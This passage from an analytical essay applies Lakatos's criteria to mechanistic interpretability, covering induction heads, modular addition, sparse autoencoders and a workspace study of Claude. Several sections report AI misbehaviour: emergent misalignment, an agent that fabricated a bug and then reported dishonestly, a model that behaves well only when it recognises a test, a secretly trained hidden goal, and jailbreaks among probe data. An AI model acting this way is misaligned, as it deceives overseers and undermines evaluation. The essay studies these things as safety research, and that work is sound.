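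Removing one head at a time can also be misleading. In the network studied in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), many heads learned to do the same thing, so the others could compensate for a missing one. When the researchers instead switched off all but one of the second-layer heads, performance correlated closely with the remaining head's strength as an induction head.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) gave evidence against the claim about large models. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which pass on a compact summary of a task. For the prompt "hot, cold; tall, short; big", such a head might pass on something like "give the opposite". The researchers removed each type in turn and concluded that function-vector heads drive in-context learning. The two groups overlapped little, although heads in each tended to score fairly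 high on the other's measure.

Part of this dispute is about the phrase "in-context learning", which is used for two different measurements. Olsson and colleagues measured how a model's error falls over a long text, while the 2025 researchers measured how well a model learns a task from a few examples. Induction heads could explain most of the first and little of the second. Many readers took the 2022 hypothesis to cover few-example tasks as well, and on that reading it has mostly failed.

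The idea has also been fruitful. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports "symbolic induction heads" in a large model, which continue an abstract pattern such as ABA even when the tokens are new. As the researchers removed the most important of these heads, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. In the control condition, the same effect required removing almost all the model's heads. Controls of this kind are becoming common. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), for example, compares removing the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer with removing the same number of random heads.

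### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and another group of co-authors trained a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to do modular addition, usually on a clock with 113 hours. They worked out its method afterwards by studying its weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that they found the network placed each number on circles of three to eight different frequencies. The network added angles on these circles. The paper also reports that they confirmed their account by removing components.

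On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420, which is the same as 60, or 2 o'clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this method the Clock. For a circle of frequency f on a clock with n hours, let k = 2πf/n. The network gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(k(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the right answer. With f = 1 and n = 113, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour 0.998, so one circle can barely separate them. One trained network used frequencies 16, 30 and 56. If they count equally, the right answer scores 3 and its neighbour about −0.47.

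*The Clock and the Pizza* showed that some networks depart from this account, and proposed another method to explain them. In the Pizza method, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 9 and 5, the midpoint is in the direction of 210 degrees, halfway out from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is 2 o'clock again. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the score is then

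|cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The new factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 9 and 3, which lie opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre, so the circle gives no answer. Networks that use this method need other frequencies to handle such pairs.

The Clock account therefore predicts that the network's confidence won't depend on how far apart the two numbers are, while the Pizza account predicts that it will fall as they approach opposite sides of a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* introduces measures based on this difference. It reports that networks switch sharply from one method to the other as their width and attention strength change, and that one network can run several imperfect copies of the Pizza method at once.

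Interpretability researchers discovered the Clock, but the natural generalisation that every network trained on this task would learn it turned out to be false. The Pizza account was a good repair because it was more specific than "some networks are different". Researchers have since disagreed about how fundamental the difference is. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the two designs use equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also proposes a single underlying algorithm and derives a prediction from it: in networks with trainable embeddings or several layers, the number of features needed should grow only with the logarithm of n. A network would therefore need only about twice as many features for a clock with 12,769 hours (113 squared) as for one with 113. The paper reports experiments that confirm this, a rare case in this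 field of a theory predicting how a quantity should scale.

### Universality and the quarrel over groups

*Zoom In* predicted in 2020 that similar features and circuits would form in different networks. Modular addition offered a way to test this because it belongs to a larger family of tasks called group operations. A group is a set of actions that can be combined, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must output the result of doing one after the other.

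*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which Nanda co-wrote, proposed that networks represent each action as a matrix (a table of numbers) and multiply the matrices, much as the Clock network adds angles. The experimenters trained several networks on each task from different random starting points. For addition on a 113-hour clock, the account explained 95 to 98 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs. Removing the components it identified raised the networks' loss, a measure of error, from nearly zero to between 8 and 11, compared with about 4.7 for random guessing. For the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon, the account explained only 46 to 68 per cent of the variation.

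The networks also used different components. One network trained on the 113-hour clock used frequencies 16, 30 and 56, and another used 11, 12 and 18. Universality therefore held for the family of possible solutions but not for the particular circuits, which varied by chance.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained to combine rearrangements and found neurons that respond to cosets, which are blocks of related actions. For example, the 120 rearrangements of five objects fall into five blocks of 24 according to where they send the first object. Stander's team thought the network combined information about such blocks. They disputed the earlier account in terms of matrices, even though both teams had carefully studied very small networks trained on the same kind of problem.

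Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024). They described structure that both teams had missed and turned their explanation into a proof about each network's accuracy. A better explanation lets a short proof guarantee higher accuracy. This is a demanding test, and for the five-object task they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy in only 45 per cent of their networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone.

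This disagreement is worrying for the field. If experts can fit two incompatible explanations to a tiny network, an explanation of a large one deserves less confidence than its plausibility suggests.

### Personas behind emergent misalignment

In early 2025 researchers found that training a chatbot to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. They discovered it by talking to the chatbot, and no theory of features or circuits had predicted it.

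To explain the misbehaviour, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare a model's activations before and after the bad training. It found several features associated with particular kinds of character, including a "toxic persona". According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), strengthening such features can cause the misbehaviour and weakening them can reduce it. The explanation was that the model had learned about villains from ordinary text, and the bad training made it act like one.

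OpenAI explained this discovery after it was made. The explanation implies that the persona exists before the bad training begins, which can be checked. That check would help answer a sceptic who says that any large change in behaviour will leave some trace in the activations, and that people will find a suitable name for it.

*Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, published in July 2026, tested this prediction by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned model existed. The researchers then tested whether these directions played a causal role, and repeated each test with random directions as a control. They reported that the bad training does use the existing directions. They also criticised earlier evidence for a similar idea because it was correlational and had no null control. Replication by another team would still help, since the same people made the prediction and tested it.

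*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), published a month later, reports more mixed results. It describes emergent misalignment in several models, which gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time. The 200 features at the extremes of its measure of change were sorted by hand. Most had nothing obvious to do with alignment, and many concerned the structure of the conversation. But features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions grew stronger in every model, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity grew weaker. The persona account predicts this pattern, although people who sort features by hand can see what they expect to see.

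### A theory of consciousness applied to language models

The most ambitious recent claim draws on global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience. According to the theory, specialised processes do most of the brain's work without awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it and the person can report it. Bernard Baars proposed the idea in the 1980s, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed it into a model of the brain.

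*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. It introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that finds the direction in the activations most likely to make the model say a given word, now or later. The lens averages this effect over a thousand texts to pick up a general readiness to say the word. At any moment, about 25 of these directions are active, and together they account for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

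The researchers chose these directions only because the model could report them, so evidence that it can report them supports no further claim. Evidence that the model also reasons with them is use-novel. In one test, Claude answered 8 to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" did not appear in the prompt or the answer, but its direction was active. When the researchers swapped it for the direction for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

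They also split the model's representation of each unspoken idea into the small part that lies along these directions and the much larger remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, or 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the swap from indirectly affecting the small part. If a part's influence depended on its size, swapping the remainder should have changed the answer more often.

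The theory also made a prediction about routine work. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers found the same pattern across eight passages.

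Gurnee and colleagues' boldest prediction was that, if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it behaves when nobody interrupts it. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give honest, principled reflections when someone paused it mid-task, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, an agent that had fabricated a software bug had to summarise its progress. The model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words such as "honest" raised the score back to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score. On a second test, a deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05 and rose only to 0.23 when they removed the relevant directions, which also worsened the original model's score.

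The improvement in behaviour is weaker evidence for the workspace theory than it looks, because a rival theory could also have predicted it. Earlier researchers had shown that training on extra reasoning text can improve a model's answers even when the text is later absent. A rival theory gave less reason to expect that removing a few named directions would undo the improvement, so that result is stronger evidence, although the removal worked much better on one test than on the other.

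Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, supplied another prediction. In the first draft of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they objected that nobody had shown "ignition" in a language model. In people, ignition is the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. They suggested showing a model stimuli of gradually increasing strength and looking for a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues then blended the names of two countries in varying proportions and put the blend into ordinary sentences. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled near one country or the other. This is among the best-dated predictions in the record, because outsiders stated what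 to look for before they saw the result. Dehaene and Naccache still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

Some independent checks exist. Nanda's contribution to the same commentary replicates some of the findings on an open-weights model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example. But Gurnee and colleagues admit that they cannot predict whether a new task will need the workspace. Until they have a rule for deciding this beforehand, they can always explain away a failed prediction by calling the task automatic.

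### How strong the record is

Someone who thinks the field is progressive can point out that researchers have repeatedly changed the protective belt and then learned something new. The Othello result at first seemed to refute the claim that features are linear, but later became the best confirmation of it. The Clock explanation did not cover every network, and the attempt to repair it eventually led to a confirmed prediction about how the number of features grows. Researchers turned the persona explanation into a claim about models that had not yet gone wrong. In 2023 a critic could fairly say that the field had explained only small networks doing puzzles, but the reflection experiment has since changed the behaviour of a commercial language model in a way that researchers had derived from a theory of its internals.

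A sceptic could object that most of these successes began as discoveries. Olah's prediction about Othello has no public record, and in most other cases the same people made the prediction, ran the test and announced both at once, so readers can't know how many predictions they made and dropped. The sceptic could add that few of the predictions gave a number, and that the same people keep appearing. Nanda co-wrote the main papers on Othello, modular addition and group operations, as well as the 2022 paper on induction heads. Where rival teams studied the same question closely, as with group operations and in-context learning, they disagreed.

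The workspace results support global workspace theory as a description of language models. They support the hard core of mechanistic interpretability only because running the swaps required assuming that concepts are directions. That assumption could have failed, so the results give the core some support, but less than the headline suggests.

The sceptic is right that the record is thin, but that doesn't make it degenerating. The Othello result, the growth of features in modular addition and the reflection experiment are enough to meet Lakatos's 1968 wording, which requires only occasional confirmation. They would not meet the stricter 1970 wording, because several steps, including the claims about induction heads and universality, led to predictions that turned out only partly true. In Meehl's terms, the field has a little "money in the bank", mostly from work on small networks. The first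 independent attempt to repeat the reflection experiment on another company's model will strengthen or weaken this record.

In the table, "same team" means that the people who published the prediction also tested it.

| Claim | How it arose | Date written down | Rival's expectation | Test | Outcome | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello model stores the board linearly | Predicted from the linear hypothesis | Before the 2023 test, but known only second-hand | A non-linear code | Linear probes and edits to activations | Confirmed | Temporal, theoretical, use |
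| Induction heads drive most in-context learning in large models | Discovered in small models, then extended | 2022 | Other heads do most of the work | Removal of heads, 2025 | Mixed; mostly failed for learning from a few examples | Temporal, theoretical, use |
| Networks trained on modular addition all use the Clock method | Discovered, then generalised | Reconstructed | Different networks learn different methods | Comparison of many networks, 2023 | Failed, though later papers argue for one underlying method | Temporal, theoretical, use |
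| Features needed for modular addition grow with the logarithm of n | Predicted from a unifying theory | 2025, same team | No particular rate | Networks trained on different values of n | Confirmed | Temporal, theoretical, use |
| Similar features and circuits form in different networks | Predicted | March 2020 | Each network finds its own solution | Networks trained on group operations, 2023 | Mixed; same family of solutions, different circuits | Temporal, theoretical, use |
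| Persona directions exist before the training that causes misalignment | Explanation of a 2025 discovery, then a prediction | By July 2026, same team | Bad training creates the directions | Extraction from a model before it is misaligned, with random controls | Confirmed by the same team | Theoretical, use |
| Training a model's reflections changes its silent reasoning | Borrowed from neuroscience, then a prediction | July 2026, same team | Better behaviour, but no dependence on a few directions | Honesty tests with and without those directions | Confirmed on one test, partly on the other | Temporal, theoretical, use |
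| Ambiguous input settles abruptly on one reading | Borrowed from neuroscience | May or June 2026, by outside commentators | Smooth change through all layers | Blended country names | Partly confirmed | Temporal, theoretical, use |

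## Classifying the field's responses to deflating results

A programme with few confirmed predictions may still be healthy, so Lakatos would look next at how its members respond when a prediction fails. In interpretability, the best case is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers built it to deal with one failure, and it did badly in several tests in 2025. Since then, they have repaired it, replaced it or turned to other work.

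To tell whether a revision belongs to one of Lakatos's three kinds of ad hoc revision, an appraiser should ask what new consequence it had and whether anyone confirmed that consequence. No cited author has sorted the history of SAEs this way.

### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

The first failure came when interpretability researchers looked for features in single neurons and found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In 2022 Nelson Elhage, Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic responded with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the features exist but overlap.

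Taken alone, the superposition hypothesis resembles the cloud of cosmic dust that Lakatos's Newtonian invokes to explain why nobody can see the predicted planet. Elhage's team found superposition in toy models, but they had designed those networks to need it. For real language models, the hypothesis made a riskier prediction, that some directions in the activations each respond to one thing even where no neuron does. Anyone who thought networks were simply tangled had no reason to expect such directions.

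Two teams used SAEs to look for them in 2023, one at Anthropic and one that included Lee Sharkey. Training an SAE means making a quantity like this one as small as possible:

loss = (squared reconstruction error) + λ × (number of active latents)

The constant λ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up to have fewer latents active at once. According to Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026), both teams reported latents that looked much cleaner than neurons, and a later comparison agreed.

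Superposition was not ad hoc, since it had new content, its main prediction came true, and it fitted the plan in *Zoom In*. However, SAEs also produce clean-looking latents on untrained networks, so such latents are weaker evidence than they seem.

In 2024 Anthropic scaled SAEs up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned that latent up, the model talked about the bridge constantly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling SAEs and studying their basic science as its two main goals. Much now depended on one assumption in the protective belt, that training for sparsity recovers the features the network itself uses.

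### The tests of 2025

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so several teams tested whether SAEs help with practical tasks. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on one such task, spotting prompts from users who want to do harm. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a chatbot's refusals. Some harmless ones only looked dangerous, for instance because they asked how many words a nasty request contained. The main test used a further 3,850 prompts from other collections, with tricks that the classifiers had not seen in training.

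The team expected SAEs to do well on these unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses all of the activations, so it can fit accidental features of its training examples. The team thought a probe restricted to a few SAE latents would instead rely on concepts such as danger and violence, which carry over to new prompts. But the linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A probe on a single latent could not fit even the training prompts. Probes on several latents could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones.

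In case the SAEs' training data had included too little chat, the team trained them further on conversations, which closed about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On unfamiliar prompts, this probe scored 0.048 below a probe trained on the original activations, or 0.039 below after the SAE's further training, so the SAE was discarding information the probe could have used.

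Smith and colleagues offered several explanations, which match Meehl's list of possible sources of a failed prediction. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly, or missed some. It may also represent accidental patterns in the training prompts just as well as the real ones. Each explanation calls for a different experiment. But they also wrote that they were no longer sure even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. This admission shows that the prediction followed only loosely from the theory, so a success would also have supported the theory less than it seemed to.

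Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same on a far wider set of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a newspaper had run a headline on its front page. They simulated a practitioner who tries five standard kinds of classifier and keeps whichever does best on validation examples, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on fresh data. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

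The researchers expected SAEs to help most under hard conditions, so they cut the number of examples, made one of the two answers rare, flipped up to half of the training labels, or changed the kind of text between training and testing. On average, SAEs gave no meaningful improvement under any of these conditions. In one test with changed text, probes learned to recognise the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then had to recognise it in altered text. One of the latents that the SAE probe relied on seemed to concern equipment for scientific experiments. Dropping such seemingly unrelated latents improved the probe a little on that task and on one other, but a third task seemed to need all eight latents.

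*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the team was "initially tricked" by promising results for SAEs, which disappeared each time the team looked hard for a strong baseline. The team also says it had wanted SAEs to win. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent. But researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

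Steering is a different task, in which researchers change a model's activations to make it bring up a chosen topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Potts and colleagues tested it with a benchmark called *AxBench* (2025), in which another language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the topic. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer with any zero scores zero. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and prompting the model to mention the topic worked much better than any other method. Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train chatbots to follow instructions, but it matters to anyone choosing a tool.

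Other findings concern the latents themselves. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. For example, an SAE's latent for words beginning with S might stay inactive on "snake", because the latent for snakes already implies the S and the sparsity penalty is lower with one active latent than with two. Anyone who trusted the label "begins with S" would be misled.

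The latents are not unique either. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that SAEs can function similarly without learning the same features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with SAEs that had one part frozen at random values. When a probe used the five best latents, the partly frozen SAEs came within 3 to 8 per cent of the fully trained ones.

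These results undermine the beliefs that SAE latents are the network's own units and that they are more useful than simpler tools, but they don't refute the hard core. The linear probe's near-perfect score even supports the idea that features are directions, though only slightly, because a probe can't show what the network uses.

### Repairing the SAE

Researchers had been improving SAEs since 2023, and many of their fixes address flaws caused by training for sparsity. One such flaw is latents that are active very often and seem meaningless. The usual penalty is proportional to the number of active latents, so its average depends only on the sum of their firing rates. Two latents that are each active on 10 per cent of tokens incur the same penalty as one active on 19 per cent and another on 1 per cent.

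Smith and colleagues added a term based on the squares of the rates. The even pair adds 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.020 and the uneven pair adds 0.19² + 0.01² = 0.036, so training discourages very frequent latents. The change largely removed them, made reconstruction slightly worse, and left the remaining latents about as easy to interpret as before, or a little easier.

The Matryoshka SAE was another repair, made in response to absorption. It is trained to reconstruct the activations with a small group of latents alone, then with a larger group that contains the small one, and so on. This penalizes general latents that fail to fire on cases they should cover. The DeepMind team called it an optimistic sign and thought Matryoshka SAEs had made substantial progress on absorption.

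Under Worrall's rule, a method earns credit for helping with a task its designers had not used, but not for reducing the flaw they built it to reduce. Newer SAEs reconstruct activations better at a given level of sparsity, but Kantamneni's team warned in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness. The new variants are ad hoc for now because nobody has clearly confirmed that they are more useful.

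Later researchers have at least adopted a harder test. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports how its SAEs perform on Kantamneni's 113 tasks. If a new SAE consistently beat the ordinary classifiers on those tasks, that would count as a confirmation.

Jørgensen and Hansen made a more successful repair by attributing the poor steering results to the labels. *AxBench* had used labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents, where a language model writes each latent's label from texts that activate it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their own questions, and matched each latent with the tag whose posts activated it most reliably. They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all.

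To avoid fooling themselves, they tuned the procedure on one layer of the model and seven of the forums, then applied it to another layer and the remaining forums. On several forums the SAE steered about as well as LoRA, a common method that adapts a model by training a small set of extra weights. The SAE still did worse than prompting, although the paper's title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

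The repair is not ad hoc. If the labels were at fault, the same SAEs should steer better with better labels, and they did. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so although some latents steer well, an SAE may not have a good latent for every topic someone needs. Prompting also did better on the new topics, so some of the SAEs' gain may have come from those topics being simpler. However, SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the topic, which depends most directly on the label.

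Other researchers recommend SAEs for a narrower purpose, discovering things nobody thought to look for, and recommend training a probe when the target is already known. The DeepMind team made a discovery of this kind when they noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by checking the punctuation. The team removed this difference, which made the test fairer for every method.

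If this narrower claim only excludes the tasks on which SAEs failed, it has no new content. It has new content if it implies that SAEs will beat other methods of exploration, but the evidence for that is mixed. Researchers have used SAEs to uncover a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model, but semantic search also did well on that task. Kantamneni and colleagues found misleading patterns in data without an SAE, by reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest. The claim is therefore ad hoc for now, although a few comparisons with simple exploration methods could settle whether SAEs are better.

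### Replacing the SAE

An SAE reconstructs the activations at one point in a network. A transcoder predicts a network component's output from its input using only a few active latents, so it describes a step in the computation. Crosscoders share one set of latents across several layers or models. Researchers had proposed both transcoders and crosscoders by the end of 2024, so nobody invented them to explain away the results of March 2025. Smith and colleagues nevertheless doubted that either would transform the field any more than SAEs had.

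Anthropic's researchers used transcoders that span several layers to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features led to which others on a particular prompt. One graph suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, represents a possible rhyme word before it begins the second line. This was a discovery rather than a prediction, but it implied that suppressing the word would change how the line ended. When the researchers suppressed it, the ending did change. Attribution graphs are therefore not ad hoc, although the same researchers drew the graphs and ran the tests.

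Transcoders and SAEs both leave something out. Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher, writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that SAEs account for only about 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Researchers therefore add error nodes to their graphs to represent what the tool failed to reproduce. If an error node has a large influence on the answer, readers can see that the explanation is incomplete. An error node is like an entry on the list of exceptions that Lakatos could tolerate for a while, except that researchers have measured its size.

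Sharkey's group took a more drastic step and moved to parameter decomposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced an early version in January 2025, again before DeepMind's results. Garriga-Alonso says the group left SAEs for theoretical reasons. The move is consistent with the programme's plan, since *Zoom In* had proposed finding algorithms in the weights.

In October 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reported a version of the method that works on language models, whereas earlier versions had worked only on toy networks. This at least partly answers Sharkey's earlier worry that the methods did not scale. The new version can also be used to build attribution graphs like those built with transcoders. Reproducing what an older tool can do is a good check on a new one, but a novel prediction would be a case where the two tools disagree and the new one is right. The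 team expects unforeseen flaws to appear as it moves to larger models. For now, the work counts as new content that has not yet been confirmed.

Other successors keep less of the original idea. For example, the Jacobian lens behind Gurnee and colleagues' workspace results finds its directions without training for sparsity. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) mentions a choice between rethinking the basic unit and giving up on latents in favour of questioning models in ordinary language. Taking the second option would mean leaving the programme.

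### Carnap and the coloured balls

Lakatos also had a test for decline that does not depend on novel facts, which makes it useful for judging work on methods. He developed it to assess the work of Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who tried to build a logic that would measure how strongly evidence supports a scientific theory. Karl Popper thought this was impossible. Most people who followed their debate thought Carnap had won, because he reasoned carefully and Popper's attempted refutations all failed.

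According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos accepted these facts but reached the opposite verdict. To solve his original problem, Carnap had to solve a smaller one, which raised smaller ones still. He solved many of them, so the work looked busy and successful to the people doing it. But he had started by asking how well scientific theories are supported and ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos said that a programme degenerates when its members solve "no other problems but those which one has oneself created". He did not mind researchers drifting to a different problem if it was more interesting than the first.

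Much of the SAE research of 2024 fits this description. Researchers trained SAEs for sparsity to find a network's features. The sparsity penalty left some latents permanently inactive, so researchers invented a correction called ghost grads. The penalty also let other latents be active too often, so they changed it. They scored how easy the latents were to interpret, then found that averaging the score over all latents could mislead, because a few frequently active but meaningless latents barely affect the average. They therefore weighted the score by how often each latent was active.

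Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has said something similar. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team wrote that it had made significant tactical errors in 2024. It had measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable version of any activation. It also could not say how small the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

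That last gap is the best evidence for the comparison with Carnap. Engineers routinely create problems for themselves, as LIGO's team did with detector noise. But LIGO's team knew how quiet a detector had to be. SAE researchers had no comparable target, so they could not tell whether a better SAE brought them closer to understanding a network.

The comparison with Carnap does not fit what happened next. Within about two years of the first papers on SAEs in language models, researchers who had invested heavily in SAEs tested them on outside problems, such as spotting harmful prompts, and published the negative results. Researchers also did not create the original problem, since neurons respond to unrelated things whether or not anyone trains an SAE. Carnap's case therefore describes a period of SAE engineering better than the mechanistic programme.

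### DeepMind's change of aim

Smith's team had only made SAEs a lower priority, but by the end of 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. They called the new approach "pragmatic interpretability". In this approach, researchers pick a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

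Their main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic measured a misbehaviour rate of 0 per cent in its usual tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers then found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did not beat this simple method.

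Lakatos's classification does not apply here because Nanda's team changed their goal, whereas an ad hoc revision protects a programme's hard core from a failure. They wrote that their new approach is not really mechanistic interpretability but something broader. They also said that ambitious reverse-engineering might still work with more time, and that they did not want everyone to stop. Their decision shows outsiders how some well-informed people rate the programme's prospects, but it does not show that the programme's central claims are false.

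An appraiser who credits the mechanistic programme with pragmatic successes, such as a probe that catches harmful prompts, could make that programme look progressive merely by changing what counts as part of it.

A few days later Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which reveals many wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that future systems will differ from current ones, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works.

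His evidence was a comparison of circuits. A circuit published in 2022 handled a simple grammatical task, working out who receives something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out a whole class of the network's layers. Gao's team trained new language models with a method that forces their circuits to be sparse, and could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. When they replaced everything outside a circuit with its average value over general text, the circuit still performed the task.

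This revision has new content, some of which Gao's team has confirmed. It also follows the plan in *Zoom In*, which expressed the hope of training networks without mixed neurons. Its weakness, as Gao acknowledges, is that his team built new models instead of explaining existing ones. Randomly chosen parts of those models are also much harder to understand than the parts in the selected circuits. Gao expects that the approach can extend to existing models, but that is a forecast.

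Gao also wrote that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding his field can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker measures and tighten them over time. Gao's admission keeps the programme's record public, as Lakatos asked, and shows how far the programme is from its goal.

One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable, because a person cannot hold all the detail of a large model in mind and could be certain about any one answer only by ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The reader added that even approximate answers are hard to get, because some components take over when researchers remove others, and asked how the ambitious side would differ from the pragmatic side if it settled for approximate understanding. This is a strong objection to complete understanding as an aim. It is weaker against the hard core, which requires only that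 people can find and understand the features and circuits. The reader also argued that there is a roadblock without giving evidence of one.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two camps, and holds that each gets something important right and misses something.

### Two readings of the same history

On the progressive reading, researchers have behaved as they should. They kept the core, changed the tools, and ran the damaging tests themselves. Superposition led to a confirmed prediction about directions. Better labels, attribution graphs and sparse training each led to a claim that somebody checked and found at least partly true. When SAEs failed, nobody responded as the polywater researchers did, by saying that their own samples were clean. Even the defenders of SAEs have named particular faults that others can look for. Garriga-Alonso, for instance, thinks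 the faults lie partly in how people write labels and partly in the assumption that features are linear directions, and he thinks giving up on SAEs now is an overcorrection.

The field can be read as degenerating because its claims have been shrinking for three years, which is the opposite of progress in Lakatos's sense. In 2023 many researchers hoped that SAE latents were the network's true concepts. By 2025 the DeepMind team regarded SAEs as one tool among several, and Garriga-Alonso, who remains hopeful, says that they "kind of work now". Researchers have also moved on to new tools without learning exactly why the old ones failed. Almost every confirmation comes from the people who built the tool. The tools have few clear wins over simple baselines, and Smith and colleagues describe most of those wins as niche or contrived.

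Lakatos's term "degenerating" fits the narrower claim that SAE latents are the network's units. The risky predictions that followed from that claim, about uniqueness and about probes on unfamiliar data, failed, and no later result has restored it.

For the mechanistic programme as a whole, the progressive reading fits somewhat better, because some replacements have led to confirmed claims that SAE research had not. The difference is small and rests on teams' tests of their own methods. The result most likely to strengthen the progressive reading would be an outside team using one of the new tools to beat a strong baseline on a task that the tool's builders did not choose.

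The table classifies each revision as of October 2026.

| Revision | What it responded to | New consequence | Confirmed? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 2022 | Neurons respond to unrelated things | Some directions respond to one thing each | Yes | Not ad hoc |
| SAE latents are the network's units, 2023–2024 | The need to find those directions | Any good SAE finds the same latents, and probes on them carry over to new data | No; both failed | Ad hoc: new content, none confirmed |
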